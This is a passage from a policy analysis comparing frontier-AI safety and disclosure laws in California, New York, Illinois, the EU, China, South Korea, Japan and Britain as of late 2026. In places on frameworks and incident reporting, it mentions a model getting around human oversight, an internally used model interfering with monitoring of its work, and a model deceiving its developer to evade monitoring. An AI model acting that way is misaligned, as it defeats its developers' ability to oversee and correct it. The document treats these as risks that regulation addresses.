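| Employees | No retaliation against staff who report dangers; notice of their rights | An anonymous internal reporting channel |
| Civil penalty | None under this law | Up to $1 million per violation |

The penalty clause applies only to "a large frontier developer", so the attorney general cannot use it against a smaller company that publishes no transparency report or misleads the public. An employee of that company can still sue over retaliation. Apart from that, most duties on smaller developers carry no penalty of their own.

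### The public safety framework

A large developer must publish its safety framework on its website. The law calls this a "frontier AI framework", and the developer has to describe its approach to ten subjects:

1. using national and international standards and the industry's best practices;
2. setting the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them;
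3. applying safeguards on the basis of those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
5. using outsiders to assess risks and safeguards;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs a new transparency report;
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering;
8. identifying and responding to serious safety incidents;
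9. making sure, through internal governance, that the company actually does all this;
10. managing catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain why.

The frameworks that companies promised in Seoul and those in the EU Code cover many of the same subjects. But California requires a company only to describe its approach to each. It sets no minimums and names no test that a company must run. The fifth item does not clearly oblige a company to hire outside evaluators, and a company that seldom uses them could simply say so. The committee's analysis calls the bill "very light-touch".

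California requires developers to publish the framework itself, a stricter rule than the EU Code's, under which a summary may be enough. No regulator reviews the California framework before publication.

### The transparency report and the summaries of internal use

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report must include the developer's website, a way for people to contact it, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. All of this could fit in one paragraph. The report does not have to cover training data, compute, energy or architecture, or the results by group that made the 2018 model card useful.

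Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and any other steps they took under their framework. A reader might learn something about safety from these summaries, but the law does not set their length or level of detail, which leaves companies a lot of room. A company can put everything in a model card or system card (a longer document of the same kind) instead of writing a separate report.

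A company does not have to issue a report for a model that it uses only internally. Such a model could still be dangerous, for example if it writes the company's code and interferes with monitoring of its work. Large developers must therefore send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The office must restrict access to staff who need the information, and the summaries are exempt from public-records requests.

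### Redactions and whistleblowers

SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and must keep the unredacted text for five years. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general request unredacted copies. SB 53 has no such clause, so the state may need to use its ordinary investigative powers to check whether a redaction was justified.

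SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk.

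If one of these employees shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A court can also order the company to pay the employee's legal fees. A large developer must run a channel for anonymous reports, give the person reporting monthly updates and inform its directors every quarter.

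As enacted, these protections cover only employees, because the legislature removed contractors in the final amendments. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* describes them as covering contractors too. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, points out that California's general whistleblower law protects any employee in the state who reports a breach of SB 53 to the government, including employees these protections don't cover.

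### How a company's own framework becomes binding

SB 53 is most unusual in having each large developer write most of the rules it must follow. The law requires the company to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and failing to comply with the framework is itself a violation.

Suppose a company's framework says that outside biologists will test every new model before release to see whether it could help someone make biological weapons. If the company releases a model without that test, California's attorney general can sue it for breaking its own framework, even if nobody was harmed and even though no California law requires outside biologists. The penalty is up to $1 million, depending on how serious the violation is, and no one else can sue. Under the Seoul commitments, the same company would face criticism at most.

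A weakness of this approach is that it gives companies a reason to promise less. It is easy to show that a company broke a promise like "we will not release a model that scores above 20% on this test", but hard to show that it broke one like "we will carefully consider test results before release". Companies cannot be vague about everything, since they have to describe their thresholds and explain material changes in public, where critics can compare versions. But SB 53 does not stop a company from openly weakening its framework, and it is unclear whether the old version still binds the company in the 30 days before it has to publish the new one.

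A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, and a far smaller share for the largest technology companies. The legislature did not specify how to count violations, so a court might treat a skipped test on five models as five violations or as one. Either way, the publicity of a lawsuit would probably worry a large developer more than the penalty.

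### New York: more detail and a supervisor with rulemaking powers

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, had a history much like California's. The version the legislature first passed required large developers to adopt safeguards against unreasonable risk, restricted the release of dangerous models, and made companies keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, as the superseded text on Counsel Stack shows. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that the legislature would pass separately, then signed the act on 19 December 2025, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) reported in March that she had also signed the changes.

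The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the original text and replaced it with language very close to SB 53. It removed the safeguard duty and the restriction on release. The two tiers, the definition of catastrophic risk, the ten subjects of the framework and the contents of the transparency report are now the same as California's.

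California requires a company's framework to describe how the company "approaches" the ten subjects, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" them. Gluck suspects that the difference between the two verbs may not matter much. The words "in detail" probably matter more, because a New York official could agree that a framework covers all ten subjects and still find that it isn't detailed enough. A company that writes one framework for both states should therefore write it to New York's standard.

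New York also created a dedicated supervisory office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The office can make rules to implement the law and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, such as having companies send it their frameworks. California's agencies have no comparable power over what developers disclose. New York's requirements could therefore become more demanding without another vote in the legislature.

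Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model or other reported information changes. It covers:

- the company's names and addresses;
- its main owners (anyone with 5% or more of a private company, or 50% or more of a listed one);
- three people whom officials can contact.

A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement, and it must pay a share of the office's costs. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. New York and Illinois both require the statement and the fee, though KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) lists them only for Illinois.

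The remaining differences are smaller. A company needs the office's agreement to report on internal use less often than every three months. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million for each violation after the first. The law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities, and has no whistleblower section.

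### Illinois: an annual filing and an outside audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois is the third state to put such duties on large AI developers and the first to require an independent audit. Apart from the audit, the act uses California's tiers, definitions and documents, and adds New York's higher penalties for repeat violations and 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

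The Illinois Act's disclosure statement and whistleblower protections apply from 1 January 2027, and its duty to publish a safety framework applies from 1 January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives these dates but none for the transparency report. The Act sets no later date for the report, so it is due for models released from the start of 2027. During 2027, large developers in Illinois will have to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. This should cause little trouble, because California already requires one.

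The Illinois disclosure statement contains the same information as New York's, but developers must file it every year with the Illinois emergency management agency. The Act also calls for the four risk summaries to be machine-readable, "to facilitate verification of model claims". This could help researchers compare many models at once, although the Act does not prescribe a common format.

Illinois protects the same group of employees as California and also lets them report to the state's emergency management agency. It also amended its general Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation against any employee who in good faith discloses a violation of SB 315. The amendment doesn't specify who must receive the disclosure. METR suggests it may therefore protect someone who goes to a newspaper, which would make it broader than SB 53 in that respect.

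### What the Illinois audit checks

From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor needs experience working with people who understand the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the audit's result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, much as companies do for financial audits, so an auditor that wants to be hired again has some reason to be lenient.

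The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary, including the unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may insist that the auditor reads them on its premises and takes no copies or notes. The auditor's report must then cover:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the Act on frameworks and transparency reports;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and how to avoid them in future;
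- the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority;
- the auditor's methods, the people involved and any conflicts of interest.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The emergency management agency and the attorney general also get the redacted copy. Even if they ask for access to the full report, the Act lets the developer keep its redactions.

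METR describes this as an audit of procedure, and the text supports that reading. For the company that promised to have outside biologists test every model, an auditor would check whether the biologists did the tests, whether managers reviewed the results before release as the framework required, and whether the transparency report summarised them. The auditor would not have to assess whether the tests were any good or whether the company had set its danger threshold far too high. A company could follow a weak framework perfectly, release a dangerous model and pass, while a company with a much safer model could have a deviation on its record for missing one of the deadlines in its own ambitious framework.

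The audit may come closer to substance in one respect, because the audited section also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. To check compliance, an auditor would need to compare the published summaries with the underlying test results. This could expose a company that described alarming test results as reassuring, but it would not expose one whose tests were too easy to find anything alarming.

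The audit does not cover the sections on incident reports, disclosure statements or whistleblowers. Still, it fills a gap in the California model, where outsiders can read a company's promises but usually can't see whether it has kept them. Illinois will also find out whether there are enough qualified auditors, two years before California's abandoned audit requirement would have begun.

### One document for three states, and further bills

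The three laws share so much wording that a company can write one framework and one transparency report for all of them if it follows New York on detail and Illinois on format. It will still have to prepare two disclosure statements on different cycles, report to three agencies and undergo an audit that only Illinois requires. On the documents themselves, Davis Wright Tremaine's view that the laws amount to a de facto national standard is more accurate than Levi and colleagues' view that a patchwork is emerging.

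Other states have continued to pass narrower AI laws. In October 2026, for example, Pennsylvania restricted deceptive advertising made with AI, according to a tracker by the law firm Sidley (2026). The proposal that would change the frontier laws most is a New York bill from Andrew Gounardes, the RAISE Act's Senate sponsor. It would require the new office to set minimum standards for safety frameworks, to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk" (LegiList, *S 10456*, 2026). Companies would no longer be free to decide how strict their frameworks are. The bill went to committee in May 2026, and LegiList shows no progress since.

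### Did the laws only codify what developers already did?

A common view is that these laws put existing practice into statute, and the legislatures partly agree. California and New York both state in their findings that the major developers had already made it an industry best practice to create, use and publish safety frameworks. According to the committee's analysis, developers also typically published model cards at release, and SB 53 accepts these in place of a separate report.

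The 2025 amendments to the bill removed or postponed very little that companies were already doing. They removed requirements for outside audits and for publishing risk assessments for internal use, both of which would have gone further than existing practice. The remaining requirements were close enough to that practice for Anthropic to support the bill.

But according to the same findings, not all developers were reporting consistently or in enough detail. The laws require a real change from companies that had never published a framework, or had published one and stopped following it. Developers that enter the market later will have to meet the same requirements even if they never signed a pledge, which matters more as more models exceed 10^26 operations.

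Some duties also go well beyond publishing the kind of document developers already produce. A large developer must now tell a state agency about the risks of models it uses only internally and run an anonymous reporting channel for its safety staff. It can be taken to court over misleading claims about its framework. From 2028, it must also let an outsider check its records.

The claim is therefore mostly right about what California's public documents contain but wrong about their legal effect. It is even weaker for Illinois, because the audit requirement was new to state law and industry lobbying had helped keep it out of California's law.

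## China, South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom, 2023 to 2026

China had binding rules on generative AI in August 2023, a year before the EU AI Act entered into force. South Korea followed in January 2026 with a law that uses the same compute threshold as the American state laws. Japan passed an AI law with no penalties in 2025, and Britain still has no law requiring model developers to document their work.

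### China's filing system

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, issued the Interim Measures for generative AI with six other government bodies in July 2023. The measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China (*Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, AGORA translation, 2023). They set no threshold for compute or revenue, so even a small company that offers the public a chatbot based on someone else's model is a "provider" with its own duties. A company that keeps a model for internal use is exempt, however powerful the model is.

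The April 2023 draft would have required every provider to apply for a security assessment before launch. The final text limits this duty to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (Library of Congress, 2023), meaning services that could spread opinions or move people to act together. Most general chatbots could do both.

According to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, these providers file the algorithm with the central regulator and the generative AI service with its provincial office. A company that only calls a filed model through an interface instead registers its application with the local office, which is simpler.

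Behind the filing is a security assessment, which the provider can carry out itself or commission from someone else. China's cybersecurity standards committee described it in a technical document in February 2024, and a national standard based on that document took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 text:

- reviewers check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data and must find at least 96% acceptable;
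- the provider keeps a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable;
- the provider keeps proof of where its data came from, such as licences for open datasets, contracts for purchased data and collection records for anything it gathered itself.

These requirements are more exact than anything in the EU's Model Documentation Form, which sets no pass mark. But many of the 31 risks concern the content of a model's answers, including whether they conflict with the "Core Socialist Values" that the Interim Measures require providers to uphold. A high score is therefore weak evidence of whether a model could help someone design a weapon.

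Chinese inspectors can ask a provider to explain the sources and types of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithms work. Officials must keep any trade secrets they learn confidential. A provider that breaks the rules may face penalties under China's cybersecurity, data and privacy laws. If those laws don't cover the violation, regulators can issue a warning, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. They can also have foreign services blocked for breaking the rules.

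The public sees very little of this. A provider must disclose the intended users and uses of its service, and the Cyberspace Administration of China publishes notices of completed filings. Its notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), lists 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications by the end of October. Cui (2025) reported 64 filed services in December 2023 and 302 a year later. Every live application must display the name of its model and a filing or registration number. A user can therefore confirm that a chatbot went through the process, but cannot read the assessment or learn what data the developer used.

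### Chinese plans for advanced models

The filing system starts when a service reaches the public, so it does little about dangers that arise while a company is still developing a model. Chinese officials have begun to work on these dangers. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the authorities started building a safety benchmark for large models, covering risks such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). The Straits Times (2026), in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, describes preparations for a loss of control over AI, a risk that also worries American and European lawmakers.

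In November, Chinese officials announced that they were also preparing safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, along with legislation on data, computing power and algorithms, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026). The officials gave no timetable, and it is too early to know whether developers will have to write anything like a Western safety framework.

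Chinese courts may give developers another reason to keep good records. Under an opinion from the Supreme People's Court, the provider of a software-based generative model is liable only if it was at fault, according to Yablonskaya (2026) in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*. The official commentary adds that developers and providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous. A company with thorough test records would find it easier to show that it had taken that care.

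### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. ZwillGen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* divides it into three tracks: transparency about generative and high-impact AI, safety for frontier models, and wider duties for high-impact systems in sensitive fields.

Article 32 requires a company to identify, assess and reduce safety risks throughout the life of its system, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Act left the ministry to set the threshold for these duties. According to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT issues package of regulations*, the draft safety notice generally set it at 10^26 operations, added criteria based on risk, and set time limits for reporting. In December 2025, the ministry said it would finalise the accompanying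 decree largely as drafted (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*).

A developer covered by California's SB 53 will already have much of the information South Korea requires, since both laws cover risk assessments, safeguards and incidents above the same compute threshold. The main difference is that California requires the developer to publish its framework and a summary of its assessments, while South Korea's Article 32 requires it to submit the results to a ministry.

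The high-impact track covers uses such as medical devices and loan decisions. Companies in this track must keep documents showing what they did to make the system safe. They must also be ready to explain its results and give an overview of the training data, as far as technically feasible. A company that builds such a product on a foundation model will need some of this information from the developer. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that one system can fall under both tracks, which gives the company two sets of duties.

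South Korea's enforcement is mild. According to Digital Watch's *South Korea sets the global standard for frontier AI regulation*, the ministry normally orders a company to correct a problem before it considers a penalty, and fines are capped at 30 million won (roughly $20,000). Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists disobeying a corrective order, refusing an inspection and failing to appoint a domestic representative among the grounds for a fine. A fine of this size would matter little to a large developer, though the developer might care about a public dispute with the ministry.

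According to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency, the ministry will generally defer these fines, as well as investigations, during a grace period of at least a year. The exceptions are cases of serious harm, such as deaths or human-rights violations. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* quotes the ministry describing the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium", and argues that the decree also narrowed the law's reach.

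That criticism is fair for 2026, but the ministry rejected requests to suspend the duties themselves, so companies above the threshold still have to assess their risks and submit the results during the grace period. If the ministry starts to investigate in 2027, a company that ignored the law in its first year will have gaps in its records that it cannot easily fill.

### Japan's reliance on cooperation

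Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it was fully in force by September. Most of it concerns the government, which must run an AI strategy headquarters under the prime minister, adopt a national plan and write guidelines in line with international norms. Businesses have a duty to cooperate with government policy. If AI harms people's rights, the government can investigate and offer guidance or advice. The Act contains no fines and does not require developers to produce any particular document.

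Japan's detailed recommendations are in the voluntary AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries published in April 2024. The guidelines advise developers to record how they collected and labelled their data and which algorithms they used, where possible in a form that outsiders can check. Developers should also inform companies that build services on their systems about technical characteristics and foreseeable risks. For the most advanced systems, the guidelines refer developers to the Hiroshima Code, which the G7 wrote under Japan's presidency. *Global AI Governance Overview* by Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), a review of more than 40 regulatory texts, draws on these guidelines and Japan's AI principles.

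Japan can revise this guidance without going through parliament. It has also had some success with persuasion, as the Japanese filings in the OECD's voluntary scheme show. But the government has little leverage over a developer that prefers not to disclose information, particularly a foreign one that doesn't depend on its goodwill.

### Britain's missing statute

British developers must follow general laws on data protection, equality and consumer protection, but no statute requires them to write a model card, publish a safety framework or report a dangerous incident with a model. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, depends on companies for access to them.

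Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee examined this arrangement in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. It praised the institute's work but pointed out that cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release, or disclosure when something goes wrong. It found ten gaps in the British system, several of which concern documentation: companies do not have to provide evidence of safety before release or report incidents, and nobody independently verifies their safety claims. Two months earlier, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights had called for an AI bill and a single regulator.

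The British government has resisted imposing binding requirements on frontier developers. In October the AI Security Institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers", although best practice might later inform formal standards. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants international principles before any British AI bill and has set no date for the bill. The government plans to pass a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which will require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but Burnham accepts that it does not fully deal with AI.

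### The Manchester Compact

Burnham proposed those principles on 30 November 2026. Britain hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at the G20, which it will chair in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails". People should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong. Developers should be open with governments and the public about known risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve good purposes, and criminals should not be able to use it.

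As a disclosure rule, the statement is about as vague as the 2023 pledges. It does not define which developers it covers, what they should write or what would happen to one that did not disclose a risk. "Quick" could mean 72 hours, as in New York, or 15 days, as in California. Some answers may come soon, because the AI Security Institute will publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The government aims for agreement at the November 2027 summit, but Burnham has acknowledged that safeguards may be needed earlier.

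The Compact's best feature is that it provides for disclosure to the public, which South Korea's safety track and China's filing system mostly do not. Its prospects depend on other governments, because most leading developers are based in the United States and China. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both countries' support. Britain has also been cautious about initiatives led by others. As of September, it had not signed a Finnish-led declaration calling for human control of AI and mandatory measures before release, according to Wingate's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (2026).

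### Who receives the documents

| | China | South Korea | Japan | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Public generative services that can influence opinion or mobilise people | For the safety track, systems at about 10^26 operations that meet further risk criteria | AI businesses generally, through guidance | Nobody by statute |
| What they write | Filings, a security assessment and data records | Results of risk assessment, mitigation and incident management | Records of data and methods; information for business customers | Whatever they agree to share |
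| Who reads it | Regulators; the public gets a name and number | The science ministry | Mainly business customers | The AI Security Institute, by agreement |
| When it is due | Before public launch | Within the ministry's time limits | No fixed date | No fixed date |
| What follows from a failure | Correction orders, suspension and penalties under other laws | A corrective order, then a small fine, mostly deferred | Advice or guidance | Nothing under AI law |

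In China and South Korea, developers' most important documents go to the government. Japan puts more weight on what developers tell their business customers. American state laws favour disclosure to the public, and the EU divides its required documents among regulators, business customers and the public.

Each choice of who receives the documents has a drawback. When documents go only to a ministry, outsiders have to trust the ministry to read them carefully and act on them. In China, they also have to trust a regulator whose idea of safety includes political conformity. Business customers know what they need for their own products but have little reason to look for risks to third parties. A company that has to publish its documents has a reason to put less in them.

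### Regions with little part in the rules

African, Latin American and Caribbean countries, and much of South and Southeast Asia, had little part in writing these rules. None of them belongs to the G7, and the binding laws come from China, South Korea, the EU and three American states. Dozens of countries supported the Hiroshima process after the G7 had written its text.

These countries have had more say in research. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) had an advisory panel with nominees from Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and others. The report makes no policy recommendations, so serving on its panel does not give these countries a say in what developers must disclose. It estimates that fewer than 10% of people use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, which may help explain why developers and lawmakers elsewhere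 give these regions so little attention.

Their absence affects what the documents contain. At a United Nations session, a speaker from a region that uses Spanish, Portuguese, Indigenous and Creole languages warned that models often perform less safely in languages with little digital data. SB 53 requires a developer to list the languages its model supports, but not to test the model's safety in each one. The speaker also feared that countries with incompatible documentation requirements or audit results could not responsibly share a health system or a judicial tool.

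Confidentiality makes the problem worse, because a health ministry in Kenya can read a safety framework that California forced a company to publish but has no right to the fuller report the company sends to Brussels or the results it submits in Seoul. The Manchester Compact could give some of the excluded countries a bigger role, since India, Brazil, Indonesia and the African Union are all G20 members, but they will still start from proposals written in Britain.

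## The rules side by side in December 2026

The EU, three American states, South Korea and China have binding rules on what developers of foundation models must document. The laws in New York and Illinois apply from 1 January 2027, and the others are already in force.

| | Developers covered | Documents | Readers | Due | If a developer fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Makers of general-purpose models above about 10^23 operations; stricter tier above 10^25 | Technical documentation, information for downstream providers, copyright policy, training-content summary; in the stricter tier, also a safety framework and Model Report under the Code | Mainly the AI Office and downstream providers; the public gets the training-content summary | By release, then updates | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
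| California | For training data, makers of any public generative system; for severe risks, developers above 10^26, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Training-data summary, safety framework, transparency report, summaries of risks from internal use | The public; a state agency for internal use | By release; every three months for internal use | Up to $1 million per violation of the severe-risk law, for large developers |
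| New York | As in California's severe-risk law | The same severe-risk documents in more detail, plus a disclosure statement | The public and a state office | The same; statement every two years | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Illinois | As in California's severe-risk law | The same severe-risk documents (framework from 2028), plus a disclosure statement and, from 2028, an audit | The public and state agencies | The same; statement and audit every year | As in New York |
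| South Korea | For safety duties, developers of systems at about 10^26 that meet further risk criteria | Results of risk assessment, mitigation and incident management | The science ministry | Within the ministry's time limits | A corrective order, then a small fine, mostly deferred |
| China | Providers of public services that can influence opinion or mobilise people | Filings, a security assessment, data records | Regulators; the public gets a name and number | Before launch | Correction orders, suspension, penalties under other laws |

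### Compute and revenue thresholds

The EU's stricter tier starts at a tenth of the compute that triggers the American and South Korean safety duties, and it has no revenue test. A small company with one powerful model can therefore face the EU's full requirements but have no duties under the American frontier laws. China has no compute threshold because it regulates services offered to the public, whatever the size of the model behind them.

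The EU's threshold is also more flexible, because the Commission can add or exempt individual models. In the three states, only a new law can extend the rules to a model below 10^26 operations, however dangerous it is.

The American revenue test is based on the previous calendar year, so a company whose revenue first passed $500 million in 2026 takes on the heavier duties on 1 January 2027, even if its models have not changed.

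Outsiders can rarely tell which companies are above 10^26. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), relied on Epoch AI's estimates. As of May 2026, these put three models above the line (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS inferred that SB 53 covers only xAI and OpenAI in practice. METR also lists Google and Anthropic as covered by these laws, which is more plausible, since Epoch AI can only estimate compute from outside. New York and Illinois will publish the names of large developers that file disclosure statements, so the public will soon have an official list of companies that consider themselves covered.

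### Three releases in March 2027

Suppose three American companies each release a general text model on 15 March 2027 in the EU, the three states and South Korea.

- Developer A's closed model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. A had revenue of $2 billion in 2026, and its model meets South Korea's further risk criteria.
- Developer B's closed model took 3 × 10^25 operations. B had revenue of $100 million.
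- Developer C's model took 10^24 operations, and C releases it under a licence that qualifies for the EU's open-source exemption.

A and B have signed the EU Code.

| Document | Required by | Reader | Due | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the model exceeds 10^25 | EU | Commission | Within two weeks of crossing the line, or of learning that the model will | Yes | Yes | No |
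| Safety framework | EU | AI Office | Approved by 1 March at the latest; sent within five business days | Yes | Yes | No |
| Safety framework | California, New York | Public | Already online; reviewed yearly | Yes | No | No |
| Safety and Security Model Report | EU | AI Office | 15 March | Yes | Yes | No |
| Technical documentation | EU | Authorities, on request | Ready by 15 March | Yes | Yes | No |
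| Information for downstream providers | EU | Downstream providers | 15 March | Yes | Yes | No |
| Copyright policy | EU | The company's own staff; publication optional | In place by 15 March | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training-content summary | EU | Public | 15 March | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training-data summary | California | Public | 15 March | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transparency report | California, New York, Illinois | Public | 15 March | Yes | No | No |
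| Summary of risks from internal use | California, New York, Illinois | State agencies | Every three months, or on another accepted schedule | Yes | No | No |
| Disclosure statement | New York, Illinois | State agencies | From 1 January, before A develops or operates a frontier model there | Yes | No | No |
| Results of risk assessment and incident management | South Korea | Science ministry | Within the ministry's time limits | Yes | No | No |

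Counting each jurisdiction separately, A has to prepare 19 documents, B eight and C three.

The American frontier laws don't cover B because its compute is too low, and they wouldn't cover it even if it had A's revenue. The EU makes a smaller allowance for size. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lets small and medium-sized firms and "small mid-caps", the next size up, put less detail in their Model Reports. B may qualify, depending on how many people it employs. Its safety evidence would go to EU regulators, while the public in the US and the EU would be guaranteed only its training-data summaries.

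C's three documents are all about data and copyright. No government in this example would require C to document any safety tests. If C's next model passed 10^25 operations, C would lose the open-source exemption and have to produce the same eight documents as B.

If A's revenue were $400 million, it would need 12 documents instead of 19. It would no longer need the state frameworks, internal-use summaries or disclosure statements, and its transparency reports would have to cover only seven basic facts.

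Five of A's 19 documents can be copies if A follows New York's rules on detail and Illinois's on format. A can reuse its California framework for New York, and it can use one transparency report and one internal-use summary for all three states.

A can adapt four more from existing texts. The EU framework can build on the state one but must cover more risks and add measurable risk tiers and forecasts of when A's models will reach the next tier. The second disclosure statement needs a different list of local offices. California's training-data summary can share a page with the EU's, and the South Korean submission can draw on the evidence in the Model Report. That leaves ten texts to write from scratch. In January 2028, Illinois will add a framework and an audit, and A can copy only the framework.

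Little of this work would help in China. Any of the three companies would need filings and a security assessment before offering a general chatbot to the public there, and the small size of C's model would not reduce these requirements. If a Chinese company downloaded C's model and built the chatbot, that company would be the provider and would have to file.

### Which risks count

The three state laws share SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers only risks of more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident. They exclude risks from the federal government's lawful activity. The EU sets no such minimum for systemic risk, and its Code also covers harmful manipulation, fundamental rights and public health.

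If A's model were very good at writing personalised political lies, A would have to assess this for the AI Office. The three states would not require this unless the lies could contribute to the kind of disaster their laws define. In China, reviewers would test the model's political answers, but partly to check that they conform to official values.

A developer can still run one risk assessment for both the EU and the US states. The developer needs to cover the longer European list, then identify which findings meet the American definition.

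### Incident reporting

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", in the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*. The Code replaces that phrase with four deadlines, listed in METR's summary. The states each have one ordinary deadline and a shorter one for emergencies. The California Legislature set the ordinary deadline at 15 days, while the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly set it at 72 hours.

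| Event | EU Code | California | New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 15 days, if it meets the state's definition of an incident | 72 hours, on the same condition |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | 15 days, if a theft of weights causes death or injury | 72 hours, on the same condition |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 15 days, if it results from stolen weights, loss of control or a catastrophic risk | 72 hours, on the same condition |
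| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days, if it meets the state's definition | 72 hours, on the same condition |
| A model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, which materially raises catastrophic risk | No separate deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| A reportable incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours |

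If a hospital's assistant built on A's model recommends a dose that kills a patient, A must report the death to the AI Office within ten days. A normally doesn't have to report it to the three states, because one death from bad advice is neither a catastrophe nor a loss of control.

The states go further than the EU on deception. Under their rules, a model hiding its actions from its developer's monitoring can be a reportable incident even if no one has been hurt, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke it. Under the EU Code, a near miss may be a reason to update the Model Report, but none of the Code's four deadlines clearly applies to this kind of deception.

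The deadlines also start at different moments. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so it cannot wait for its investigation to finish. The 24-hour warning goes to whichever authority suits the emergency, such as the police, and the developer must still file the ordinary report.

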